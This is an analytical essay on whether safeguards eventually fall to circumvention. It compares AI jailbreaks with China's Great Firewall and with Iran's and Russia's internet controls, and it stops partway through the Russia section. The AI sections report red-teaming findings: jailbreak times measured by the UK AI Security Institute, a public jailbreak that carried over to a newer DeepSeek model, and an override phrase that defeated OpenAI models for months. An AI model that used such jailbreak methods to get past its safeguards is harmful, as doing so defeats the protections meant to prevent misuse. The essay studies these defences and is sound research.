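# Do Safeguards Lose to Circumvention in the Long Run? Evidence from Censorship, Copy Protection, Game Consoles and AI

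## The claim that safeguards can always be bypassed, and how to test it

A safeguard is a technical or legal measure meant to stop people from using a system in a forbidden way. Examples include a national firewall that blocks foreign news sites, the encryption on a film disc, the check that keeps unapproved games off a console, and the training that makes an AI model refuse to help with a weapon. Circumvention means getting past the safeguard to use the system that way. All of these safeguards have a history of circumvention, from which many people conclude that someone determined enough can get past any safeguard, so attackers win in the long run.

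In AI, a circumvention is usually called a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Pliny the Liberator, a prolific and pseudonymous jailbreaker, holds that every model can be jailbroken whatever its safety features, and that malicious use will always move to open models or workarounds, according to TWiT's *The Truth About AI Guardrails*, a summary of a podcast interview. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI, predicted that attackers will keep winning until developers find more principled defences. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a mathematical proof in 2026 that no finite set of guardrails holds against every possible prompt. The companies mostly agree. Anthropic calls full resistance to jailbreaks "probably impossible"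 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of its own models.

These people are not all claiming the same thing, though.

### Three claims in one

"Any safeguard can be bypassed" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence:

- The existence claim: some way past the safeguard always exists.
- The discovery claim: someone always finds it.
- The defeat claim: enough people use it to defeat the safeguard's purpose.

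Vassilev's proof establishes that there are prompts that bypass a system's safeguards, but it does not give a method for finding them. Vassilev advises continuing to harden the system until finding a new break takes more resources than attackers have.

A flaw can exist for decades before anyone finds it. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security partly relies on. Because the flaws are mathematical, they "have always existed", but the companies found them only in recent months, while testing AI models they had not yet released.

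The discovery claim has so far held up well for AI models. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports on two years of attacks by a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models. The team had jailbroken every model it tried, but the effort varied widely. One model took about 10 minutes to jailbreak with an attack the team already knew, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours.

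The defeat claim needs different evidence, because a break can be real and known but still nearly useless. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives an example. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog can occasionally get into that person's bank account, since some people use such names as passwords. But learning the names of a million customers' dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield, so most customers are unharmed even though the weakness is well known.

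*Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (Herley, 2014) explains why this happens so often. An attacker who wants money needs the average gain from an attack, including failures, to exceed the average cost, which includes finding victims worth attacking. If one target in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, the attacker must find a visible trait that is 500 times more common among profitable targets than among the rest, and few such traits exist. An attack that works well against a chosen victim may therefore be unprofitable as a business.

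Herley confined the argument to attackers who want money, and it applies poorly to some AI risks. Copy protection on a film fails when very many people copy it, but a safeguard against helping someone build a biological weapon might fail if a single capable person gets through. "Enough people" can mean ten million or one, depending on the safeguard's purpose, and the defeat claim is much easier to establish when the number is small.

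### Why attackers seem to have the advantage

The usual argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need only one hole, while the defender must close every one. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson illustrated this with a hypothetical program containing a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, the attacker, can test for 1,000 hours a year and so finds about one bug. Brian, the defender, can test for ten million hours, 10,000 times as many. By Anderson's count, Brian finds 100,000 bugs in that year, leaving a 90% chance that he misses Paddy's bug. Anderson's inputs in fact give about 10,000 bugs and a 99% chance, so Brian is even worse off than Anderson calculated.

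The argument depends on systems having many holes, as Anderson recognised. A single fix may remove a whole family of bugs, and designers may be able to shrink the security-critical part of a system until testers can find every flaw in it. Language models seem harder to secure in these ways because an attacker can write any text, and, according to NIST's account of Vassilev's work, there are effectively limitless ways to hide harmful intent in ordinary language.

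Attackers also move second, so they can study a defender's design for as long as they like after its release. Williams-King and colleagues say that AI developers mainly patch each method after someone has found it. Patches can be slow, and by their account one short phrase could override developers' instructions to OpenAI's leading models for 22 months.

A bypass can also be copied. *Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016) uses the term "class break" for a single discovery that defeats every copy of a system at once. Picking a mechanical door lock takes skill and time, and so does picking the next one. With the electronic locks on hotel rooms, one person who finds a design flaw may be able to make a key card that opens every door, and if that person publishes the software, people with no skill can do the same. Something similar happened with the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. *Security Stress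 Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### What defenders can do about it

In *The worst truism in information security*, Alex Gaynor objects that the one-hole argument treats every system as either secure or insecure. Working defenders ask what resources an attack requires and what the attacker would gain. They can patch the hole, detect the people using it, ban them, prosecute them, or limit what a successful intruder can reach. Monitoring even reverses the argument, because a single mistake can expose an attacker who must stay hidden.

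*Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, from the US policy group ARI, makes the same case for AI. It calculates that if five layers of defence each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, one attack in 100,000 gets through. Independence is doubtful, because attackers choose their inputs, and someone who understands the layers will look for an input that gets past all of them. ARI mentions research that tried to do this.

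Most of these replies also require the defender to still have access to the system after release. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can inspect requests, close accounts and change its filters overnight. A film studio has no such control over a copied file on a stranger's hard drive. It can still sue or press for prosecution, but only if it can identify the person and find a court willing to act.

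The idea of buying time has a simple formula, which comes from Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*. Let P be protection time, meaning how long the barrier resists once an attack begins. Let D be the time the defender takes to detect the attack, and R the time to respond. The system is secure if

P > D + R

Schwartau illustrates the rule with a jewellery shop. The window breaks at once, so P is zero. The alarm registers the break within a second (D), and the robbers expect the police to take two minutes to arrive (R). The shop's exposure is D + R, or 121 seconds, and the owner's problem is how much a thief can take in that time. Schwartau recommends setting P to zero for computer networks as well, since nobody knows how long their defences would last.

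The Davies figures show how a better barrier could give a provider time to respond. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider needs an hour to notice a jailbreak attempt and another hour to close the account. It would be too late to stop a jailbreak that takes ten minutes to develop, but in time to stop one that takes seven hours. This benefit disappears if the attacker can practise where the provider cannot see, for instance on a console at home or on an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A fast response also doesn't help much if the first successful answer has already done the damage.

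### Five measures

Five measures make it possible to compare a firewall with a games console or a chatbot:

- Time to first break runs from a safeguard's release to its first publicly known defeat.
- The cost of a break covers money, hours and skill. Finding a break and using one need separate figures, because after a class break the finder has borne nearly all the cost and everyone else gets in for almost nothing.
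- The share of users who benefit is the fraction who actually obtain the forbidden use. The defeat claim depends heavily on this number, which is often the hardest to get.
- The duration of a break runs until a patch, a ban or a new design closes it. A flaw in a chip that nobody can rewrite lasts as long as the chip.
- Collateral damage is legitimate use that the safeguard blocks, by mistake or by design.

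A defender can make almost any safeguard look good by ignoring its collateral damage, such as the harmless requests it blocks. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate AI systems that inspect traffic to and from a model and block what looks harmful. It deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably innocent, which it calls a safety margin. When Anthropic retrained a classifier in June 2026 to stop one reported jailbreak, the new version blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

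In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. It scores how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could obtain it. Duration is only a possible reason to raise the score, and the scale leaves out the burden on ordinary users. Unlike the five measures, however, it accounts for a jailbreak becoming less serious as other tools catch up. In one hypothetical example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a grave flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. This would have been serious before other tools could find the flaw, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

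So a safeguard only has to hold for its protection window, the period during which it must work to achieve its purpose.

### A worked example

The length of that window can matter more than the strength of the safeguard. A simple way to see this is to divide the value that falls before the break by the total value, which gives the share of value protected.

If a game's weekly sales halve every four weeks, the share of all sales that falls before week T is 1 − 2^(−T/4). When someone breaks the copy protection at week 12, weekly sales have halved three times, so one eighth of the total is still to come and the safeguard has protected 87.5%. For something whose value stays constant for ten years, or about 520 weeks, a safeguard broken at week 12 has protected 12/520 of the value, about 2.3%.

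The other measures change the result too. The table keeps the first break at week 12 and varies what happens next.

| What happens after week 12 | Value halves every 4 weeks | Value constant for 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| The break is permanent and everyone uses it | 87.5% protected | 2.3% protected |
| The break is permanent and one user in ten uses it | 98.8% | 90.2% |
| A patch closes the break after 4 weeks, and no other follows | 93.8% | 99.2% |
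| Breaks recur: 12 weeks of protection, then 4 without, repeatedly | 93.3% | about 75% |

All of these figures are illustrative. They also assume that each user of a break destroys the full value of that use, which overstates the harm from piracy, since not every illegal copy replaces a sale. Still, the right-hand column shows that when value lasts for years, the date of the first break alone is a poor guide to the outcome, which depends on whether the defender can close the hole and how many people use it first. Even if breaks and fixes continue indefinitely, the defender can keep three quarters of the value.

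The calculation does not work where harm does not build up gradually. If one leaked answer could contribute to a catastrophe, a safeguard that holds in 99% of weeks still leaves a serious risk.

### What the record leaves out

Time to first break counts only public breaks, and people who find a way in often have good reason to keep it secret. A RAND study by Ablon and Bogart gives rare evidence of how long such secrets last. It examined zero-day exploits, which attack software flaws unknown to the software's maker, held privately by one research group. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that the exploits had an average life of 6.9 years. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years, and over half of the flaws were still unknown to the public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP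 Debate* points out that the collection is small and perhaps unusual, so the averages may not apply to consoles or chatbots. But the study does show that a safeguard can be open for years without any publicly known break. The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026 would also have left no public trace if Anthropic and OpenAI had told only the US government.

Public reports of breaks can mislead in the other direction. Davies's team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on requests related to biological misuse, but about ten minutes on other harmful requests. A screenshot of the easier kind of break, posted on launch day, is weak evidence of how well the protection the developer worked hardest on holds up.

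Finally, systems that nobody attacks look strong. Herley observes that most assets escape "not because they are impregnable but because they are not targeted". An unpopular console that no skilled person tried to break can have the same blank entry for "time to first break" as one that withstood ten years of expert effort. A long period without a break is good evidence of strength only when there is some sign of how hard people tried.

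## China's Great Firewall and the tools built to get past it

The Great Firewall is the set of filters that China's government uses to block people in the country from reaching foreign websites and services it objects to. *Measuring the Great Firewall's Multi-layered Web Filtering Apparatus* (Hoang and Feamster, 2024) traces its design to the late 1990s and describes centrally managed devices, spread across the networks at China's border, that inspect traffic and break forbidden connections. The censor keeps control of this safeguard because it can watch traffic as it crosses the border and change the filtering rules at any time.

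### Lists of names and words

The simplest filters check traffic against lists of banned sites and keywords. Before a browser can open a site, it has to look up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). The firewall watches these lookups and answers those for banned sites with a false address, which usually arrives before the true one. A second filter searches unencrypted web requests for banned site names and keywords, and a third reads the site name that browsers normally send unencrypted at the start of an encrypted connection. When a web request matches, the firewall forges messages that make both computers close the connection.

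Citizen Lab's *GFWatch* (2021) describes a system that tested 534 million domains between April and December 2020 and found that the firewall's DNS filter blocked more than 300,000 of them. In *GFWeb*, Hoang, Dalek and colleagues (2024) tested 1.02 billion domains over the 20 months to September 2023. According to Hoang and Feamster, in an average month the filter for unencrypted web traffic blocked 528,000 domains, the DNS filter 247,000 and the filter for encrypted traffic only 24,000. They attribute the last figure to the extra work of inspecting encrypted connections, which seems to lead the censor to reserve that filter for the sites it cares about most.

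Blocklists also block unrelated sites. One rule aimed at torproject.org, the site of a well-known circumvention tool, matched every name ending in those letters, including mentorproject.org. Rules like this blocked about 41,000 unrelated domains, roughly 13% of the blocked domains Citizen Lab had found. Hoang and colleagues later found that the censor had fixed this problem, along with a separate flaw that let through some forbidden requests sent in fragments. Both flaws had appeared in published research, which the censor's engineers can also read.

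### Proxies, Tor and active probing

List-based filters work only if they can identify a connection's destination. A proxy is a computer outside the country that fetches forbidden pages for the user, so the only destination visible to the firewall is the proxy. A virtual private network (VPN) does much the same for all of a device's traffic and encrypts it.

The censor then has to find the proxies, and it can do so quickly. *Detecting Censor Detection* (Fifield, Tsai and Zhong, 2017) recounts the firewall's response in 2014 to VPN Gate, a service with a public directory of servers. The firewall blocked the directory three days after launch, and a day later it began collecting and blocking server addresses automatically. VPN Gate's operators mixed unrelated addresses into their list so that the firewall would block innocent servers too. Six days after that, the firewall began checking that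 an address belonged to VPN Gate before blocking it.

Tor, a network that hides who is talking to whom by passing traffic through several volunteer-run relays, originally had a similar weakness. It publishes a list of its relays, and China blocked all of them. Tor then added bridges, unlisted relays whose addresses users obtain a few at a time. China responded with active probing. When the firewall detected a connection that began the way Tor connections usually do, it contacted the same server and tried to start a Tor session. If the server responded as a bridge would, the firewall blocked it. *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* (Wu, Sippe and colleagues, 2023) dates the first odd-looking probes to August 2011 and the probing of Tor to 2012.

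Active probing makes few mistakes because the firewall tests a suspected server before blocking it, but it has to keep testing to maintain the block. In *How China Is Blocking Tor* (2012), researchers ran two bridges on one machine in Singapore and let the firewall find and block both. They then set one to refuse connections from everyone except their test computer in China. After about 12 hours that bridge became reachable again, while the other stayed blocked. The firewall evidently drops a block when its scanners can no longer reach the server.

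Developers responded with protocols that ignore probes. The disguise that Tor came to recommend, obfs4, requires users to prove they know a secret before the bridge answers, so a censor who knows only the bridge's address learns nothing by connecting to it.

### How long new relays lasted

Most people who use bridges select the default ones from a menu in Tor Browser instead of obtaining a secret one. The browser comes with a few default bridges whose addresses anyone can read in its source code, so any censor able to block Tor should be able to block these on the day they appear.

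Fifield and Tsai (2016), in *Censors' Delay in Blocking Circumvention Proxies*, measured how long the firewall took to block new default Tor bridges by trying to reach them from China every 20 minutes for about five months. The firewall blocked five successive batches 7, 2, 18, 11 and 36 days after release, although some of the addresses had by then been public for 57 days. It never blocked four bridges that appeared only in a version of Tor for Android phones. It blocked all the bridges in a batch at the same time, on weekdays during Chinese working hours. Fifield and Tsai suspect that people found the addresses at irregular intervals and an automatic process then loaded them into the firewall.

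Fifield and colleagues kept measuring and saw the firewall's blocking improve. At first it blocked only the port a bridge used, a numbered channel on the server, so an operator could restore the bridge by moving it to another port on the same machine. In October 2016 the firewall began to block whole addresses. It also began to block new bridges before their release, soon after they were added to Tor's public source code. The researchers had left one bridge in the code but marked it as unused, and the firewall ignored it until they activated it. A person reading the file would probably have noticed that bridge, so the researchers concluded that a program was now reading the file.

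Within a year, new default bridges went from giving Chinese users days or weeks of access to giving them none. This mattered more than the survival of the secret bridges, because a study that Fifield and colleagues cite found that over 90% of bridge users relied on default ones. The faster blocking also makes the earlier delays look like a matter of priorities, since the addresses had always been public and the censor had already automated a harder task against VPN Gate in 2014.

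### Blocking whatever looks random

The obfs4 disguise, Shadowsocks and VMess are all fully encrypted protocols. An ordinary encrypted web connection starts with a readable exchange in which the two computers agree on how to encrypt the rest. Fully encrypted protocols scramble every byte from the start, so a filter has no fixed pattern to match. In May 2019 the firewall began to identify likely Shadowsocks connections by the length and randomness of their first packet, and then to probe the servers. Developers made the servers resist probing, and the improved versions worked in China for 14 months from September 2020.

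On 6 November 2021, users reported that circumvention tools that fully encrypt their traffic had stopped working. The firewall was now blocking these connections in real time based on how the traffic looked, without first probing the server. Wu and colleagues worked out how it did this by sending made-up data from computers in China to their own servers in the United States and recording which connections failed.

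A byte has eight bits, each 0 or 1, so there are 256 possible bytes. The researchers first sent each one repeated 100 times, in up to 25 connections. Forty of the 256 triggered blocking, and all forty had exactly four ones. To find how far the share of ones could be from half and still trigger blocking, the researchers then sent 401 strings of 50 bytes, containing anything from zero to 400 ones. The firewall blocked strings with an average of between 3.4 and 4.6 ones per byte. Encrypted data nearly always falls in this range because its bits look random, with 0 and 1 equally likely. Ordinary traffic tends to contain text or padding that makes the split between ones and zeros less even.

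Thirty more bytes have four 1s but did not trigger a block. All thirty were printable characters, such as letters and digits, and this led the researchers to several more rules. The firewall let a connection through if its first packet met any one of five conditions:

- It averaged at most 3.4 or at least 4.6 ones per byte.
- Its first six bytes were printable.
- More than half of its bytes were printable.
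- It had more than 20 printable bytes in a row.
- It opened like ordinary web traffic, encrypted or unencrypted.

The censor therefore worked from a rough description of normal traffic and treated everything else as suspect, so it did not need a description of the tools it wanted to stop. This is close to an allowlist, which blocks everything except what the censor has approved. Iran and Russia have at times used allowlists on a much larger scale.

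### What false alarms cost the censor

Such a crude test also catches traffic unrelated to circumvention. Wu and colleagues applied the rules to 1.7 billion connections at the University of Colorado Boulder between July and September 2022, without blocking any, and found that the rules would have blocked about 0.6%. The researchers expected little or no circumvention on an American campus, so nearly all of those blocks would have been mistakes. The rate may differ for Chinese traffic, but this is the best available estimate.

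Wrongly blocking 0.6% of innocent connections is a serious problem when few connections go to proxies. Suppose one connection in 1,000 goes to a proxy and the rules catch every one. Out of 100,000 connections, the firewall would block 100 to proxies and about 600 innocent ones, so six blocks in seven would be mistakes.

The censor limited the damage by applying the rules to only a small share of addresses. Wu and colleagues scanned a tenth of the internet's IPv4 addresses and got usable results for 5.5 million, of which 98% were unaffected. Most of the affected addresses belonged to companies that rent out servers, where people often set up proxies. Large delivery networks such as Cloudflare and Akamai, which carry traffic for many popular sites, were largely unaffected.

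Even at the affected addresses, the firewall let most matching connections through. Judging by how many attempts it took to trigger a block at 109,489 addresses, each connection had a 26.3% chance, independent of the others. This was harsher than it may seem, because one block also cut the user off from the same port on that server for up to three minutes. The chance that at least one of n connections triggers a block is

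1 − (1 − 0.263)ⁿ

which is 78% for five connections and 95% for ten. Browsing through a proxy can easily produce that many, so the proxy soon becomes unusable. A legitimate program that only occasionally sends random-looking data usually gets through.

Wu and colleagues think the censor wanted to spare legitimate traffic, and perhaps also to save computing power by checking only a quarter of connections. Either way, the censor had a detector that could catch several popular tools at once and chose not to use it on most of the internet.

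The detector was also easy to evade. On 13 January 2022 the researchers showed developers a small change that made the first packet meet one of the exemptions. By the next day, 69 days after the blocking began, three tools had added it. Wu and colleagues considered the change a stopgap that the censor could defeat fairly easily, yet it still worked in February 2023. They could still trigger the blocking on 7 March 2023, but it had stopped by 15 March, which they confirmed by scanning 142,827 previously affected addresses.

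In a conference talk, Wu and colleagues compared these dates with the political calendar. The blocking of fully encrypted traffic began two days before a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee, and it had stopped two days after the end of the legislative session that gave Xi Jinping another term as president. A separate wave, against tools that imitate ordinary encrypted web traffic, began on 5 October 2022, 11 days before a party congress. *GFW Technical Review 14*, a 2026 overview by an individual blogger, reports that the censors accept more false alarms during the annual legislative session. If the firewall is tightened for political events, some of its harshest measures only need to work for a few weeks. The blocking of fully encrypted traffic fits this explanation less well, since it ran for 16 months.

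### How many people go around it

Working circumvention tools are weak evidence that censorship has been defeated if hardly anyone wants them. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) reported an experiment that separated whether the tools work from whether people want them. Their 2018 draft gave earlier estimates of use: a 2010 study found that about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly bought circumvention tools, a 2012 US congressional report put usage at 1% to 8%, and a 2015 survey found that about 5% of urban residents actively circumvented censorship. These estimates measured different things, so they cannot show a trend. Although 3% is a small share, it would still be about 22 million of the 721 million people online in China in 2016.

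Chen and Yang recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities in late 2015. At the more prestigious university, 22% already used a circumvention tool, compared with 3.4% at the other. The researchers randomly chose two thirds of the 1,476 students who did not already use one and gave them 18 months of free access to a premium tool, which normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up. They also encouraged some of these students to read foreign news. The researchers could see which foreign sites the students visited, but not what they read on encrypted services such as Google and Twitter.

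Of the students who got the tool without encouragement, only 55% activated it. Missed messages are an unlikely explanation, because 86% of students who received a free video-streaming account in the same way activated that within a week. Of those who did activate the tool, 27% were not active users. Among the active users, fewer than 5% regularly read foreign news sites. Multiplying these figures gives

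0.55 × 0.73 × 0.05 ≈ 0.02

so at most about 2% of the students with free access became regular readers of foreign news. The active users spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, but mainly on things like Google, YouTube and social media. Some of that may have been political, which would make 2% too low as an estimate of how many saw censored material.

Newsletters encouraging students to visit foreign news sites had little effect, but quizzes that paid $2.50 for an answer from the front page of the Chinese-language *New York Times* raised reading of that site from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week. Much of the increase lasted after the payments stopped, and 23% of the encouraged students later paid to keep the tool. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, adds that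 the newly exposed students reported 21.3% less trust in China's government. Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated the value of uncensored news, partly because censorship had kept them from discovering it.

The political scientist Margaret Roberts has argued that censorship can work without blocking everything. According to Chen and Yang's summary of Roberts's 2018 account, the Chinese system takes advantage of low demand by adding friction, such as slow connections, while placing few explicit constraints on ordinary people. A small inconvenience is enough to stop someone who only mildly wants to read a foreign newspaper. The experiment supports the claim about low demand, but it also suggests that friction is not the whole explanation, because the students still mostly ignored the news after a fast, free tool removed most of the inconvenience.

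This kind of censorship copes less well with sudden demand. When China blocked Instagram in September 2014, many users got around the block and then visited other banned sites for the first time, according to work by Hobbs and Roberts that Chen and Yang cite. COVID-19 also increased circumvention and access to sensitive topics, according to a 2022 study by Chang and colleagues listed in *China (Great Firewall)*, a research catalogue from Lantern, which makes a circumvention tool. In the Beijing experiment, the encouraged students spent 157% more time than usual on the *New York Times* in the week that news broke of the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore wealth.

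The students who had only the free tool, however, did not respond to censored news this way. A distant political story seems to motivate people who already know where to look, whereas a pandemic or the loss of a favourite app gives everyone else a reason to learn. The censor can tighten its filters before a party congress because the date is known in advance, which is not true of a pandemic.

### From 2023 to 2026

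One blocking campaign ended in March 2023, but China did not stop blocking circumvention tools altogether. Tor Project's *Blocking of Snowflake in China, 2023-05-12 to 2023-05-15* (2023) records that Snowflake, a Tor disguise that sends traffic through short-lived volunteer proxies, failed that May, though only for a few days.

The censor also extended its filters to QUIC, a newer protocol for encrypted web traffic. In GFW Report's *中国防火长城 (GFW) 已具备QUIC SNI审查能力*, a notice that the firewall can now filter QUIC by site name, researchers warned that outsiders could overload the new filter or misuse it to cut off some kinds of traffic between China and the rest of the world. The researchers reported the second flaw to China's national computer emergency centre.

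On 20 August 2025 the firewall did far more damage by itself when it blocked all connections on port 443, the channel that encrypted websites normally use. GFW Report said the block caused "massive disruption" and described the event as anomalous. The censor had earlier spared 98% of addresses, so a block this broad makes little sense as deliberate policy. It may have been a mistake or a test.

A large leak in 2025 gave outsiders a rare look at the work of Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells filtering equipment, and MESA, a research laboratory. According to Lantern, the leaked documents confirm that Geedge's product can support a method of finding proxies by association, in which the censor looks up which servers a known user of circumvention tools contacts, then who else contacts those servers, and so on. In a simulation that Lantern summarises, an aggressive version with a very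 accurate detector found nearly all long-lived proxies but also blocked about half of the innocent servers. Short-lived proxies like Snowflake's stayed more than 95% reachable.

Pressure has also grown on the businesses that sell access. When Chen and Yang began their experiment in 2015, no Chinese law explicitly regulated the use of VPNs. Now, according to *GFW Technical Review 14*, using one is illegal, and because few people can run their own proxy, enforcement concentrates on the operators who do it for them. Chinese blog posts summarised by Lantern describe a wave of enforcement in April 2026, in which authorities reported VPN resellers' connections and had them cut. The posts also mention two users fined 300 and 500 yuan. They are weak evidence of the campaign's scale, but they give specific details of how it worked.

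They report that one popular service, LetsVPN, left mainland China that month after its engineers tried for 20 days to restore it and failed. One blogger thinks the censor had learned to recognise how the LetsVPN app opened a connection, which would have let it cut off hundreds of thousands of users at once. If that is right, it was a class break in the censor's favour. *GFW Technical Review 14* gives this risk as a reason for circumvention developers to keep many different tools in use, even though a single good tool would be simpler to maintain. Services that could switch servers quickly held up better in April, but some raised their prices and others offered slower connections, adding to the friction Roberts described.

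## Iran and Russia: blocking everything that is not approved

China's firewall lets most traffic through unless a rule forbids it. An allowlist blocks all traffic unless a rule permits it, which removes much of the circumventer's advantage. Moving to an unknown server no longer helps, because the filter blocks unknown servers too. Disguised traffic has to resemble or pass through something on the list, which the censor controls.

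Such disguises exist. Websites often share internet addresses, so an approved address can also lead to an unapproved site. *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026), an article by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, reports that in August 2026 the ministry asked hosting companies to move approved sites into separate blocks of addresses. An industry source said that some sites get approved as online shops and later offer a VPN. The censor can close these holes by tidying or shortening the list of approved sites.

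The drawback of an allowlist is collateral damage. Omitting a payment system or a foreign supplier cuts off the businesses that rely on it, whereas omitting a banned site from a blocklist only leaves that site reachable. Iran's government has accepted far more of this damage than Russia's has.

### Iran in June 2025

Nearly all of Iran's international traffic passes through gateways that the state can control. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) describes two, a state telecoms company and a smaller one that mainly serves universities. Iran has also built the National Information Network, a domestic network of sites and services that can keep running when the rest of the internet is unreachable.

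During the war with Israel in June 2025, Iran's government kept the country nominally connected but filtered traffic at the border. It returned false addresses for foreign sites, admitted only approved types of traffic and searched what remained for circumvention tools. Aceto and colleagues estimate that international traffic fell by about 90% and that the disruption lasted about two weeks. Filterwatch, a digital-rights project that monitors Iran's internet, seems to count only the most severe phase, which began on 18 June, lasted about 60 hours and cut traffic by as much as 97%.

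Circumvention still worked for many people. Circumvention Corpus' *Findings*, a catalogue of claims extracted from research papers, records that Psiphon kept 1.5 million simultaneous users, about a third of its usual number in Iran. Psiphon is a free tool that switches between several connection methods. BeePass, which had more than 500,000 daily users when the shutdown began, tested different disguises on live connections to learn what the filter was blocking. Ceno, a browser whose users pass web pages to one another, grew from 600 active participants to about 8,000 within a month. Tor use collapsed during the blackout but recovered quickly afterwards.

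The government also blocked text messages carrying login codes from abroad, so people could not sign up for many VPNs or foreign messaging services. The tools therefore worked best for people who had set them up in advance.

Tor's developers had prepared for this kind of filtering by placing test computers inside Iran. *Staying ahead of censors in 2025* (meskio and shelikhoo, 2025) explains that these computers showed which large web services could still carry a user's first contact with Snowflake, the disguise that Tor users in Iran relied on most. This approach works only if the censor leaves at least one such service reachable.

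### January 2026

Protests began across Iran on 28 December 2025. The authorities first slowed or cut connections in particular districts, then shut down the internet across the whole country on 8 January. Belson (2026), in *What we know about Iran’s Internet shutdown*, used data from the internet company Cloudflare to show that traffic fell by nearly 90% in half an hour and reached effectively zero that evening. The next day it was below 0.01% of its earlier peaks. This time the government also cut the domestic network, text messages and even landlines.

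Aceto and colleagues date the blackout to 8–18 January and conclude that no tool that relied on ordinary internet connections could work during it, though Filterwatch heard of minor successes with a few proxies. In those first days the list of approved users and services was so short that a disguised connection had almost nothing to imitate.

Satellite internet was the main way around the blocking, because it bypasses the state's gateways. Since 2022, civil-rights groups had helped smuggle in about 50,000 terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite service, and Starlink waived its fees for Iranians in January. The government jammed the signals, which at times destroyed up to 80% of the data in some areas and had little or no effect in others. It also searched Tehran for dishes on homes, according to *Iran’s internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (Prakash, 2026). Using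 Starlink carries a prison sentence of up to two years. Filterwatch estimates that the terminals connected thousands of people, in a country of about 92 million.

Far more people, from hundreds of thousands to possibly millions, used a messaging app that ran on servers inside Iran. It let them talk to each other but did not connect them to the outside world. Much of this use probably came later in the blackout, because the domestic network was also down at first.

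Psiphon's *To Russians with Love* (2026) reports more than 9.5 million Iranian users on 30 January, which it calls the peak of the restrictions. But international access had partly returned on 27 January, so the figure shows how quickly people turned to a circumvention tool once they had a connection, not whether Psiphon could get through the blackout. The measurements cited by Aceto and colleagues list Psiphon as still blocked after the shutdown, so a tool can fail an automated test and still have millions of users.

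The internet returned with different levels of access for different people. Everyone could reach a short list of foreign services, including Google Search, Gmail, app stores and ChatGPT, but Instagram, Telegram and YouTube still required a circumvention tool. Officials and trusted supporters had "white SIM cards" with unrestricted access. Under a pilot at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce, merchants could apply for international access if they proved their identity in person, registered a fixed internet address and signed a pledge not to misuse it. On 12 February, traffic was still at 58.9% of its level before the shutdown.

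### The 88-day shutdown and the position now

The government cut international access again on 28 February 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel began military strikes. Traffic fell more than 98% from the previous week's level, according to Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation*, but this time the domestic network kept running. Banks, shops and state media could operate while the public stayed cut off, which made a long shutdown easier to sustain.

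The state also began selling exceptions. Its "Pro Internet" plan, initially limited to 500 customers, required a business licence and a special SIM card. It charged 8,000 tomans (about $0.05) per gigabyte for ordinary foreign traffic and 40,000 for sites that Iran normally blocks. Meanwhile, text messages from a sender labelled "POLICE" warned people that they could lose their phone line and be prosecuted if they repeatedly connected to the international internet.

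Starlink owners set up home servers to share their connections, which Filterwatch thought might multiply each terminal's reach by up to 20. Even if all 50,000 smuggled terminals had worked and each had served 20 people, they would have reached about a million people, roughly 1% of the population. Fewer terminals were getting into the country, and some sellers were asking $4,000 for one, about twice the price earlier that month.

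The shutdown lasted 88 days, until 26 May, according to *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026). Demand for circumvention rebounded at once, and *Iranians want to reconnect with the outside world* (TechRadar, 2026) reports that sign-ups to Proton VPN from Iran rose by 17,500% on 28 May. A month later, users interviewed for *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) said that connections were slower than before and that Instagram and TikTok were extremely hard to reach even with a VPN. On 1 December, an opposition news site still described restricted access, rising prices and a lucrative black market in VPNs (Novak, *Iran’s Internet*, 2026).

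### Russia's second attempt on Telegram

Russia started from a weaker position. In 2018 its regulator, Roskomnadzor, tried and failed to block the messaging app Telegram by blocking the internet addresses it used. Re: Russia's *The Second War with Telegram* traces the present system to this defeat. A 2019 law required every internet provider to install filtering equipment that Roskomnadzor controls, and the main installation was complete by 2023.

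The regulator could then target larger services. It blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, slowed YouTube in 2024 and restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram in August 2025. In February 2026 it began slowing all of Telegram, and by late March only about one in four attempts to reach the app on a phone or in a browser succeeded.

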